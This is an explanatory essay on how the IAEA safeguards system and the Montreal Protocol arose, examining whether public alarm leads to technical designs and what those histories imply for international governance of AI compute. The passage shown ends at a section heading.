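# The IAEA, the Montreal Protocol and the path from public alarm to technical design: precedents for governing AI compute

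## What are the two regimes, and why are they compared with AI compute?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Both are examples of international technical regimes, which consist of rules agreed among states and the bodies, measurements and procedures that make the rules work. In recent years scholars and company heads have looked to such regimes, and to the IAEA in particular, for ways to govern the computing hardware behind artificial intelligence.

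### The IAEA and nuclear material

The IAEA was founded in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech and eleven years after governments began to argue over a far more ambitious plan for international control. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the agency's mission as both promoting nuclear energy and controlling it. The agency's controls are called safeguards, a system for verifying that states do not use nuclear material and plants for weapons. Verification means checking whether a party keeps its commitments.

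Most of these commitments come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Carlson and colleagues note that the NPT also permits military uses that do not involve an explosion, such as submarine propulsion.

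The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025. In 2024 it reported more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or a little over two per site. Inspectors are therefore absent most of the time, and the agency relies on equipment between visits. In 2025 it had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The agency cannot punish anyone. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that it inspects, weighs the evidence and reports to the United Nations Security Council, and that enforcement then depends on the Council's member governments.

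All this effort goes into watching uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hard part of making a bomb. A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Very few materials sustain the reaction fast enough, and the ones that matter in practice are plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. (Isotopes are forms of one element whose atoms differ in mass.) Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction.

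Enrichment raises that 0.7 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a typical weapon. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to exploit a difference in mass of little more than 1 per cent, usually by spinning uranium in gaseous form through long series of centrifuges. Plutonium scarcely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and anyone who wants it must then dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and extract it chemically, a process called reprocessing.

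Either route takes large, specialised industrial plants. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs, spent most of its money on making the material. Its physicists were so sure of the simpler of their two designs, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, that they never fully tested it before use. A state without the material cannot build a weapon, however much its scientists know, so inspectors have something physical to count.

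### The Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is meant to protect the ozone layer from "manmade ozone-depleting substances", in the words of NOAA's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2023), an explainer from the US government's atmospheric agency. The best known of these substances are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. According to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a brief from IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, chemists created CFCs in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that caught fire or gave off noxious fumes. By the mid-1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and solvents for cleaning electronic parts. The 1987 treaty covered CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Governments have since added other chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide and,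 in 2016, hydrofluorocarbons, which do little damage to ozone but warm the climate.

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, practically every state, and limits how much of each controlled chemical they may produce and consume. Developing countries follow slower schedules than rich ones and receive money to help them comply. Governments report their own figures, and no inspectorate like the IAEA's checks them. Three standing panels, covering science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, advise the parties on whether to strengthen the controls. IISD credits the controls with setting the ozone layer on course to return to its pre-1980 state, which is a large part of the Protocol's appeal as a precedent.

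Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. About 90 per cent of natural ozone is in the stratosphere, between ten and fifty kilometres up. Only about three in every ten million molecules of air are ozone, but they absorb all of the sun's UV-C radiation and most of its UV-B. A thinner ozone layer lets more UV-B reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

CFCs reach that height because they are so stable. Most gases with chlorine in them react or wash out in the rain before they rise far. CFCs do neither, so they accumulate in the lower atmosphere, and the winds spread them around the globe and eventually carry them upwards, as NOAA explains. In the stratosphere they meet strong ultraviolet light, and the conversion that NOAA describes begins: the light breaks the molecules apart and sets chlorine free. A free chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in a cycle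 with ozone (O₃) and with the single oxygen atoms (O) that ultraviolet light also produces:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

When the two lines are added together, the chlorine cancels out. An ozone molecule and an oxygen atom have become two molecules of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom can react again. The chlorine is a catalyst, and NOAA estimates that a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Near the poles, in late winter and early spring, reactions on cloud particles produce unusually large amounts of chlorine monoxide (the ClO above), and ozone loss becomes severe. This causes the "ozone hole" that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985, eleven years after the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the underlying theory.

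The politics of the Montreal Protocol follow largely from the chemistry of CFCs. CFCs released in one country thin the ozone layer over every other, so no government can protect the ozone above its own territory alone. And because CFCs stay in the air for decades, the ozone layer recovers only long after a ban begins to cost money.

### AI compute

AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation they perform. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, developers use chips to process enormous quantities of text and other data while a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. This process is called a training run. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, a training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

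Engineers count the work in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. For language models a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six consists of roughly two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model of 400 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens would thus need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

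The same total can be approached from the side of the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice and by the length of the run. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, work at 40 per cent of it for 100 days. They perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly the same figure. So someone who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they have been running can put a ceiling on the size of the training run without seeing any of the software. (Twice the chips would finish in half the time, which means that a count of chips alone is not enough.)

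Algorithms and data are much harder to control than chips because they are information, which anyone can copy easily. Chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power. They also come from very few firms. Nvidia designs the largest share of advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, traces the fullest statement of this case to Sastry and colleagues. They argued in 2024 that tangible hardware and a concentrated supply chain give governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not. Some proposals would have an international body monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium.

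Sastry and colleagues themselves saw limits to that comparison. Chips emit no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material. A training run also produces a file of weights, which a thief or a careless developer can release regardless of what happens to the chips, and nothing in the nuclear field quite corresponds to that. One might add that highly enriched uranium differs measurably from reactor fuel, while a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

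The resemblance to CFCs is in the structure of the industry. Like AI chips, CFCs were a manufactured product with a dominant supplier, the American company DuPont. The Protocol limits production and trade, so no one has to police each refrigerator owner. Writers on AI have discussed this resemblance less than the nuclear one. Hatz's review of nuclear comparisons lists other precedents, including bodies for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics, but not the Montreal Protocol, though one would not expect to find it in a review on that subject.

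### What the precedents are supposed to show

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international oversight body for AI similar to the IAEA. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is modeled on Eisenhower's speech and would have participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that don't join. Baker, who studied the record of nuclear arms control in 2023, thinks verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a problem of a size that diplomats have handled before, if the work starts early and focuses on things like chips. Stewart, in a 2023 criticism cited by Hatz, argues that the two fields are too different for the IAEA model to be useful, because AI is digital and hard to detect and so much of the research takes place outside governments.

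Short histories of how the two regimes began tend to follow the same pattern, in which a frightening event soon leads to political action. Carlson and colleagues begin with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which made control of the atom a matter of the highest priority and led the American, British and Canadian leaders to call for "effective enforceable safeguards" within months. IISD begins with a world "struck with fear" at the ozone hole over Antarctica and says the Protocol followed two years later.

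The general claim is that public alarm produces a political mandate, and governments then commission a technical design. A mandate is a political decision that obliges or authorises someone to act. It can be a law, a government's instruction to a committee or a treaty article, such as the NPT's requirement that states accept safeguards. A technical design is a method for carrying out the mandate. It specifies what to measure during inspections, who measures it, how often and how accurately. The NPT does not specify how much plutonium can be unaccounted for at a plant before it becomes a concern, so specialists had to work that out.

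The claim is best treated as a hypothesis because it combines an order of events, a cause and a statement about who asked for the engineering, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right. There is already some reason to doubt it. According to IISD's chronology, governments adopted a plan of action on ozone in 1977 and decided to draft a convention in 1981, years before the ozone hole was known. For the NPT, Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, point to the superpowers' new vulnerability to each other and their common interest in keeping the bomb from spreading, rather than to public fear. The nuclear test ban is a useful third case because governments directly commissioned a monitoring design.

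Whether the methods would work on chips is a separate question from whether public alarm leads to a mandate. Seals and cameras might work well in a data centre even if alarm had played no part in creating the IAEA. Alarm might also lead to a mandate for AI, as the hypothesis predicts, and engineers might still find nothing usable in the nuclear methods. Hatz argues that a precedent can be valuable even then, as a source of concepts, a warning of what will fail, or proof that statesmen once took seriously ideas that now sound extravagant. Many of the scholars in her review expect a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in overall charge, rather than a single copy of the IAEA.

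Whether the three-stage claim is true matters in practice to anyone who wants rules on AI compute, and the diplomacy of 2026 has made it matter more. If the claim is true, the political decision comes first, and the engineering can wait until governments ask and pay for it. Wasil observed in 2024 that experts still disagreed about whether, when and how the dangers of advanced AI would appear, whereas the dangers of the atomic bomb had been plain since 1945. On the three-stage view, that disagreement is the main obstacle. If the claim is false, a government that decides it wants an agreement may find that nobody has built the means to verify one.

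## How did fear of the bomb lead from a commissioned plan to the IAEA?

The plan that governments argued over in 1946 fits the three-stage claim better than almost any other case in nuclear history. Fear of the bomb was widespread by the autumn of 1945. That November, the American, British and Canadian leaders committed themselves to international control, and within two months the American government had asked a group of experts to work out how to do it. But no government ever carried the plan out. The IAEA grew from a much smaller proposal that a later American president made in 1953, when the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb.

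### The alarm of 1945

A few scientists were worried about the bomb before the public knew it existed. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to approach the Soviet Union about international control before an arms race began. He persuaded neither, and Churchill thought him close to criminal for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of nuclear policy from 1944 to 1951, finds that serious work on control hardly began until after Hiroshima, largely because secrecy kept almost everyone who might have done it from knowing about the bomb.

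After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, many Americans expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. Scientists from the Manhattan Project formed associations, gave interviews and radio talks, and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of what the bomb could do. About thirty of them went to Washington between October and December to lobby. They argued that there was no "atomic secret" to guard, since the basic science was public and the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years.

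Americans feared the bomb but did not agree on a remedy. In September 1945, according to polls that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, about 70 per cent opposed sharing its secret with other countries, but 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October only 17 per cent favoured control through the UN Security Council, though 67 per cent wanted the powers to agree never to use the bomb in war. A politician could have taken these answers as support for almost any policy that looked like action. Still, there is fairly direct evidence that alarm helped to produce a mandate. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that domestic pressure pushed President Truman to accept the principle of international control before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had even tried to get something from Moscow in return.

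On 15 November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed at a conference in Moscow in December, and the General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946. The Assembly's resolution, which Bernard Baruch quoted in the speech reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), told the commission to make proposals for exchanging basic scientific information, keeping atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protecting states that complied through "inspection and other means". The commission was to proceed in separate stages. The resolution did not settle whether disarmament or inspection should come first, and the two superpowers spent the rest of the year on that question.

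### The commission

On 7 January, without waiting for the United Nations, Byrnes appointed a committee of five under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science; General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project; and John McCloy, a lawyer and former assistant secretary of war. Byrnes asked them to study the controls "necessary to protect this Government", so that the American delegate to the UN commission would be prepared. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Byrnes also wanted the State Department, not Congress, to control atomic diplomacy.

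At its first meeting, on 14 January, the committee decided that nobody could judge safeguards apart from the plan they belonged to. It handed the question of the overall plan to a Board of Consultants, which first met on 23 January. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, chaired the Board. The other members were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory. As the only nuclear physicist on the Board, Oppenheimer taught the others the subject and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, wrote much of the Board's report.

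The Board worked almost full time for seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished on 16 March. Its members had expected only to list some options with their strengths and weaknesses, but they agreed on a single plan. They set it out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), generally known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Byrnes released it as a basis for discussion and avoided calling it policy.

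### Why the Board rejected inspection on its own

Like most people who had thought about the bomb, the Board began with the idea that nations would outlaw atomic weapons and international inspectors would check that they complied. After studying this idea in some detail, the Board unanimously abandoned it.

Producing nuclear power and making a bomb require most of the same steps. Under a simple ban on weapons, each nation could still build its own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and only its promise would keep it from using them to make a bomb. Because a bomb made in secret could decide a war by surprise, every government would have reason to doubt its neighbours' promises, and that doubt would itself be a reason to cheat.

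A technical committee of Manhattan Project specialists helped the Board work out what inspectors would have to do. They would need to watch every stage from ore to weapon, along every possible route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own. They would also need to know as much as the people running the plants, because the technology was changing fast and inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

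The Board considered the human difficulties even more serious. One estimate was that a single diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, keep track of where scientists worked, and look into industrial secrets. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would resent this as much as anybody. They also doubted that able scientists would take the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. Sooner or later someone would bribe or threaten an inspector, or accuse a government of doing so, and turn a technical dispute into a diplomatic one.

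The Board still called inspection a vital component of any system, and it set out to find what else a system would need before inspection could work.

### Dangerous and safe activities

Its answer was to change what counted as a violation. This was possible because the problem had a bottleneck. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be converted into an explosive, but only by someone who already has a good deal of uranium. Rich deposits of either seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, so the area to watch was limited. (The Board also believed that no one would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but a fission bomb has to set it off, so the bottleneck held.)

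The Board called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, any of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning that into a weapon. By this test uranium mining was dangerous, though an early step, as were enrichment, reactors that made plutonium, the plants that extracted it, and research on atomic explosives. The Board considered small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine safe. Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts were marginal, but the Board was willing to call them safe if they ran on specially treated fuel under some supervision.

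An international Atomic Development Authority would carry out all the dangerous activities itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and large reactors, and lease treated fuel to governments for the safe uses. It would also do research on explosives, so that no one could get ahead of it. Safe reactors depended on fuel from dangerous ones. By the Board's figures, each kilowatt generated in safe reactors required about one kilowatt generated in dangerous ones, so the Authority would generate roughly half the world's nuclear electricity.

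The Authority's monopoly would make violations much easier to detect. If nations could own uranium mines, an inspector who found one would have to find out what the ore was for. Under the monopoly, a mine owned by anyone else would be illegal whatever its purpose, so finding it would be enough to establish a violation. The Board called such a discovery a "red light". It also argued that a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too large and unusual to hide. Routine inspection could then be limited to surveys of raw materials and visits to leased reactors by the Authority's own engineers, who would help as well as inspect. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

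A government could seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and the Board proposed no more than a token guard to defend them. Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one state seized its share, others could do the same. A seizure would warn the others and leave them with a roughly even start in building bombs, which the Board thought preferable to a surprise attack.

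The transition to international control was harder to plan. The United States would hand over knowledge and plants in stages, but the Board didn't specify when the country would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that what American negotiators would have to disclose at the beginning might cut the time a capable country needed to build its own bomb from five years to four. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the plan also left unclear whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or passed to the United Nations, and they suspect the vagueness was deliberate.

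### The denaturing claim

Denaturing was meant to make fuel safe. It involves mixing a nuclear explosive with another isotope of the same element, so that the mixture still works in a reactor but cannot readily be used in a bomb. Only an isotope-separation plant can undo the mixing.

Much depended on this idea, because it allowed the Board to leave power reactors in national hands. The Board said that a country could reverse the process with a large effort, and that better bomb designs might one day make treated material usable, but readers tended to miss these qualifications. Within days of the report's publication on 28 March, other scientists were attacking the idea, and Groves, who had sat on Acheson's committee, called together twelve leading Manhattan Project scientists to clarify it, including Board members Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto.

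Their statement of 9 April, archived as the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), was much more cautious than the public discussion had been. The twelve estimated that a country starting from nothing would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and treat enough material for a significant number of bombs. But they thought it unwise to count on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed. For some materials, denaturing would only make the bomb weaker. They expected denaturing to play a "helpful part" in the larger plan but denied that it could be a system of control in itself.

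Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided. They are right about plutonium, because weapon designers can make an explosive from the mixture of isotopes that an ordinary power reactor produces. But the uranium fuel in most of today's power reactors is in effect already denatured, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan, and gave him power to shape the policy. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. When he addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, he kept the Authority but changed much of the rest of the plan.

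Baruch's largest change was to propose that the treaty fix penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally, separating bomb material or seizing the Authority's plants, and that no great power be able to veto them. He argued that once the Authority had plants in many countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so a long debate in the Security Council would be fatal. He also loosened the Authority's ownership of mines and refineries, which pleased private industry. He told the delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when an adequate system of control was working.

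Delegates applauded the speech and then complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no UN veto would stop them. Baruch nevertheless emphasized the clause so much in public that he could hardly retreat from it.

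Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the plan was unfair in a more basic way. He argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch's survey of the world's ores would make it disclose what it had at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, gave his government's answer on 19 June, proposing a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require governments to destroy existing stocks within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own law. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto would remain. The Soviet delegation later insisted, in a statement in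 the UN records, that the commission's task had been to prohibit atomic weapons and establish control, and the resolution does ask for both.

Under Baruch's proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States was still armed, whereas Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone knew whether the controls worked. Historians believe that Moscow never expected Washington to accept Gromyko's proposal.

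### Technically feasible, politically dead

The commission had meanwhile asked its scientists whether control was possible. Their report, which a UN catalogue dates to 27 September 1946, found that it was "technologically feasible", as quoted in The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946). A Soviet representative, Alexandrov, also signed the report, which the magazine took as the first hint that Soviet policy might be softening. The magazine also complained that the daily papers had given the report less than a hundredth of the space they gave to a murder trial.

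It did not bring the governments closer either. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) adopted the scientists' conclusions, including the special role of uranium and thorium, but the dispute over the veto continued. The commission approved the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss's New York Herald Tribune story (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but the report had not yet gone there.) The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Talks continued until the summer of 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August of that year.

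Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have saved the plan. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and disliked foreign missions on Soviet soil. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or even desirable. Redrafting the plan could not have removed the underlying problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed a great deal about Soviet defences, which Stalin saw as a threat in itself.

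American support for international control was also weaker than it looked. Some supporters were idealists, but others were what Zaidi and Dafoe call cautious or cynical cooperators. These officials backed control because it was popular, because it served their department, or because a Soviet refusal would be useful propaganda, and they dropped it once it seemed to require a real concession. Baruch may have preferred no deal to a compromise. By the middle of 1946 the administration had largely stopped hoping for agreement and was negotiating for the effect on public opinion.

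Secrecy made all this worse. Groves controlled what others could know and used that control to win arguments. He said the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected it much sooner, but the project's security rules kept them from challenging him properly. Military planners were poorly informed too, and in January 1946 they drew up a war plan calling for 196 atomic bombs when the country had only a handful. People who believed that the United States had a large arsenal and would keep its monopoly for decades had little reason to trade that monopoly away.

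Public fear could also change direction. In February 1946, while the Board was still at work, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada. Support for international control fell, and support for military control of atomic energy at home rose. The public was no less alarmed than before, but it now feared the theft of the bomb's secrets as well as the bomb itself, and the two fears led people to support opposite policies. This complicates the three-stage claim. Alarm had helped to produce a mandate, and the mandate had produced a serious design, but by the time the design was ready, public alarm no longer consistently favored international control.

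### Atoms for Peace

Seven years later, the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. Britain had tested a bomb in October 1952, the United States had exploded a hydrogen device a month later, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its power from fusion. President Eisenhower's advisers had been drafting a speech to tell Americans frankly how destructive the new weapons were, an effort known in the White House as Operation Candor. The drafts were so bleak that Eisenhower wanted to add something hopeful.

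On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed a kind of bank to the UN General Assembly. The governments principally involved would each contribute some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international atomic energy agency, which would store it, guard it and lend it out for medicine, agriculture and electric power. He did not ask any government to give up its mines, plants or bombs. Although the agency later became famous for its inspections, one reason he gave for the plan was that it could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

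Eisenhower feared nuclear war and hoped that a small joint project would lead to larger ones, but he also saw an advantage in the Cold War. In his diary that week he noted that the United States could contribute two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The plan could also win the United States prestige among countries without nuclear technology and open a market there. Since 1946, American law had prevented firms from selling reactors abroad, and Britain and the Soviet Union might soon be doing so. Congress relaxed the law in 1954. Public anxiety about the bomb was part of the background, but the public was not campaigning for a uranium bank.

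The Soviet government replied at first that a ban on nuclear weapons had to come before anything else. Molotov also told John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, that the proposed reactors would themselves produce material for bombs and spread it around the world. Dulles's aide Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was right. Lilienthal's Board had started from essentially the same point.

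### The Statute and what was lost

The United States went ahead in 1954 with a small group of mostly Western governments, which drafted a charter for the agency. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition during 1955, and by early 1956 it belonged to an enlarged group of twelve, together with India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia. A conference of more than eighty states at UN headquarters in New York then revised the text. Governments began signing the Statute of the IAEA on 26 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957.

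By then inspection had returned as a condition of assistance. A state that received materials, equipment or services through the agency had to promise not to use them for any military purpose and to let the agency check. For such projects, Article XII of the Statute lets the agency examine the design of a plant, require accounts and reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times" to the places, people and data they need. If the agency finds a breach, it can withdraw its help, and it must report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The same rights apply when governments ask the agency to monitor an agreement between them, but a state that builds its own plants and asks the agency for nothing does not have to accept inspection.

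India objected to this. Homi Bhabha, who directed its atomic programme, argued that poor countries in need of help would have to accept controls, while the nuclear powers and any other country with an independent industry would be exempt. The sharpest dispute was over plutonium from assisted reactors. Some governments wanted the agency to take charge of it, and others thought this would give the agency a permanent hold over their energy supply. The compromise in Article XII lets states keep what they need for research and for reactors, and allows the agency to require them to deposit the rest with it.

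The table sets the Statute beside the three proposals of 1946.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan | IAEA Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines, enrichment plants, plutonium reactors | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages the dangerous ones | States keep them | States keep them |
| What counts as a breach | Any dangerous activity outside the Authority | The same, plus misuse of licensed plants | Making, holding or using atomic weapons | Military use of assistance or of other items under safeguards |
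| Who responds | Other states, alone or together | The UN, with fixed penalties and no veto | Each state under its own law; the veto stays | The agency cuts off help and reports to the Security Council; the veto stays |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage left open | The United States disposes of them once control works | Owners destroy them within three months | No provision |

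The most serious loss was in the top row. Once states kept their own enrichment plants and reactors, a reactor outside international ownership was no longer the simple warning sign the Board had relied on. Inspectors would have to establish whether a lawful plant was serving an unlawful purpose, which the Board had thought hopeless between rivals. The 1957 agency avoided the worst of this problem because its job was much smaller. It watched only the plants it had helped or been invited to watch, while the rivals of 1946 went on building weapons it had no right to count. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpiles at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

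The bank did not succeed either. Little material ever passed through the agency, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to sign agreements directly with the countries they wanted to help, and wrote their own inspection rights into them. In 1946 the Board had wanted the same organisation to develop atomic energy and to control it, because it believed only people who built reactors would know how someone might misuse them. The IAEA inherited both tasks, though it advises on reactors and does not own the industry.

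The Statute gave the agency a right to inspect but, like the later NPT, did not specify the technical design of safeguards. The agency's staff and member governments later worked that out in a series of documents that began in 1961.

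## How were IAEA safeguards designed, and how do they work?

The IAEA first had to work out safeguards for JRR-3, a small research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium supplied through the agency. The Board of Governors, the member states that direct the agency's work, argued at length over the reactor before approving rules for it in 1959. In 1971 the Board approved a system for entire countries. This order of events fits the three-stage claim fairly well, because the NPT obliged states to accept safeguards before anyone had designed that system. But the designers had a decade of inspections to draw on, and the treaty's drafters seem to have known roughly what inspectors could do.

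### The rules of the 1960s

Countries that exported nuclear technology began inspecting their customers before the IAEA did. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed cooperation agreements with 42 countries, all of which had to accept safeguards. At first, some exporters only sent officials to see whether the buyer was using a reactor as promised. Later, according to Carlson and colleagues, the officials also audited records of nuclear material, measured some of the material on the spot and took samples back to a laboratory. The IAEA built its own system on these practices.

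Several governments resisted IAEA safeguards. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) describes the opposition first-hand. Fischer was a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's Statute and then worked for the agency until 1982. The Soviet Union compared the safeguards to a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries. India and its supporters still distrusted foreign controls. Some West European governments wanted to protect Euratom, the nuclear community they had founded in 1957, which had its own inspectors.

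The Board approved the first general rules in January 1961 and published them as Information Circular 26 (INFCIRC/26). They covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and the material that went into or came out of them. Getting the rules accepted also required limits on inspectors, which were set out in a separate directive. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government chose the airport or port where inspectors arrived and the roads they took, and could have officials accompany them everywhere.

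The technical work was fairly simple. Reactor fuel comes in separate elements, so inspectors could count them to confirm that nobody had diverted the uranium inside. They also had to make sure that no one had put undeclared uranium in or around the core to make plutonium. The agency started in 1962 with sites in Japan, Finland and the Congo, along with four reactors that the United States had volunteered.

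In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly gave IAEA safeguards its full support. Fischer attributes this partly to better relations with the United States after the Cuban missile crisis and to the quarrel with China, which the Soviet Union had helped towards a bomb, but above all to Soviet worry about West Germany's growing nuclear industry. The Board could now move faster. INFCIRC/66, approved in 1965, covered reactors of any size, and revisions added reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968, but not enrichment plants.

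An agreement under INFCIRC/66 applied to particular items. If a state imported a reactor under safeguards, the safeguards also covered any plutonium the reactor made. But the same state could lawfully build another reactor from its own resources and keep inspectors out of it. There was not yet much to inspect. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens (2010), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, recalls that before 1970 the material under safeguards consisted of highly enriched fuel for research reactors and fairly small amounts of natural uranium.

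States promised not to use safeguarded items for "any military purpose", but this wording also left a gap, because it did not explicitly rule out nuclear explosives described as peaceful. In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The agency then changed the standard promise to rule out nuclear explosives of every kind.

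### Article III

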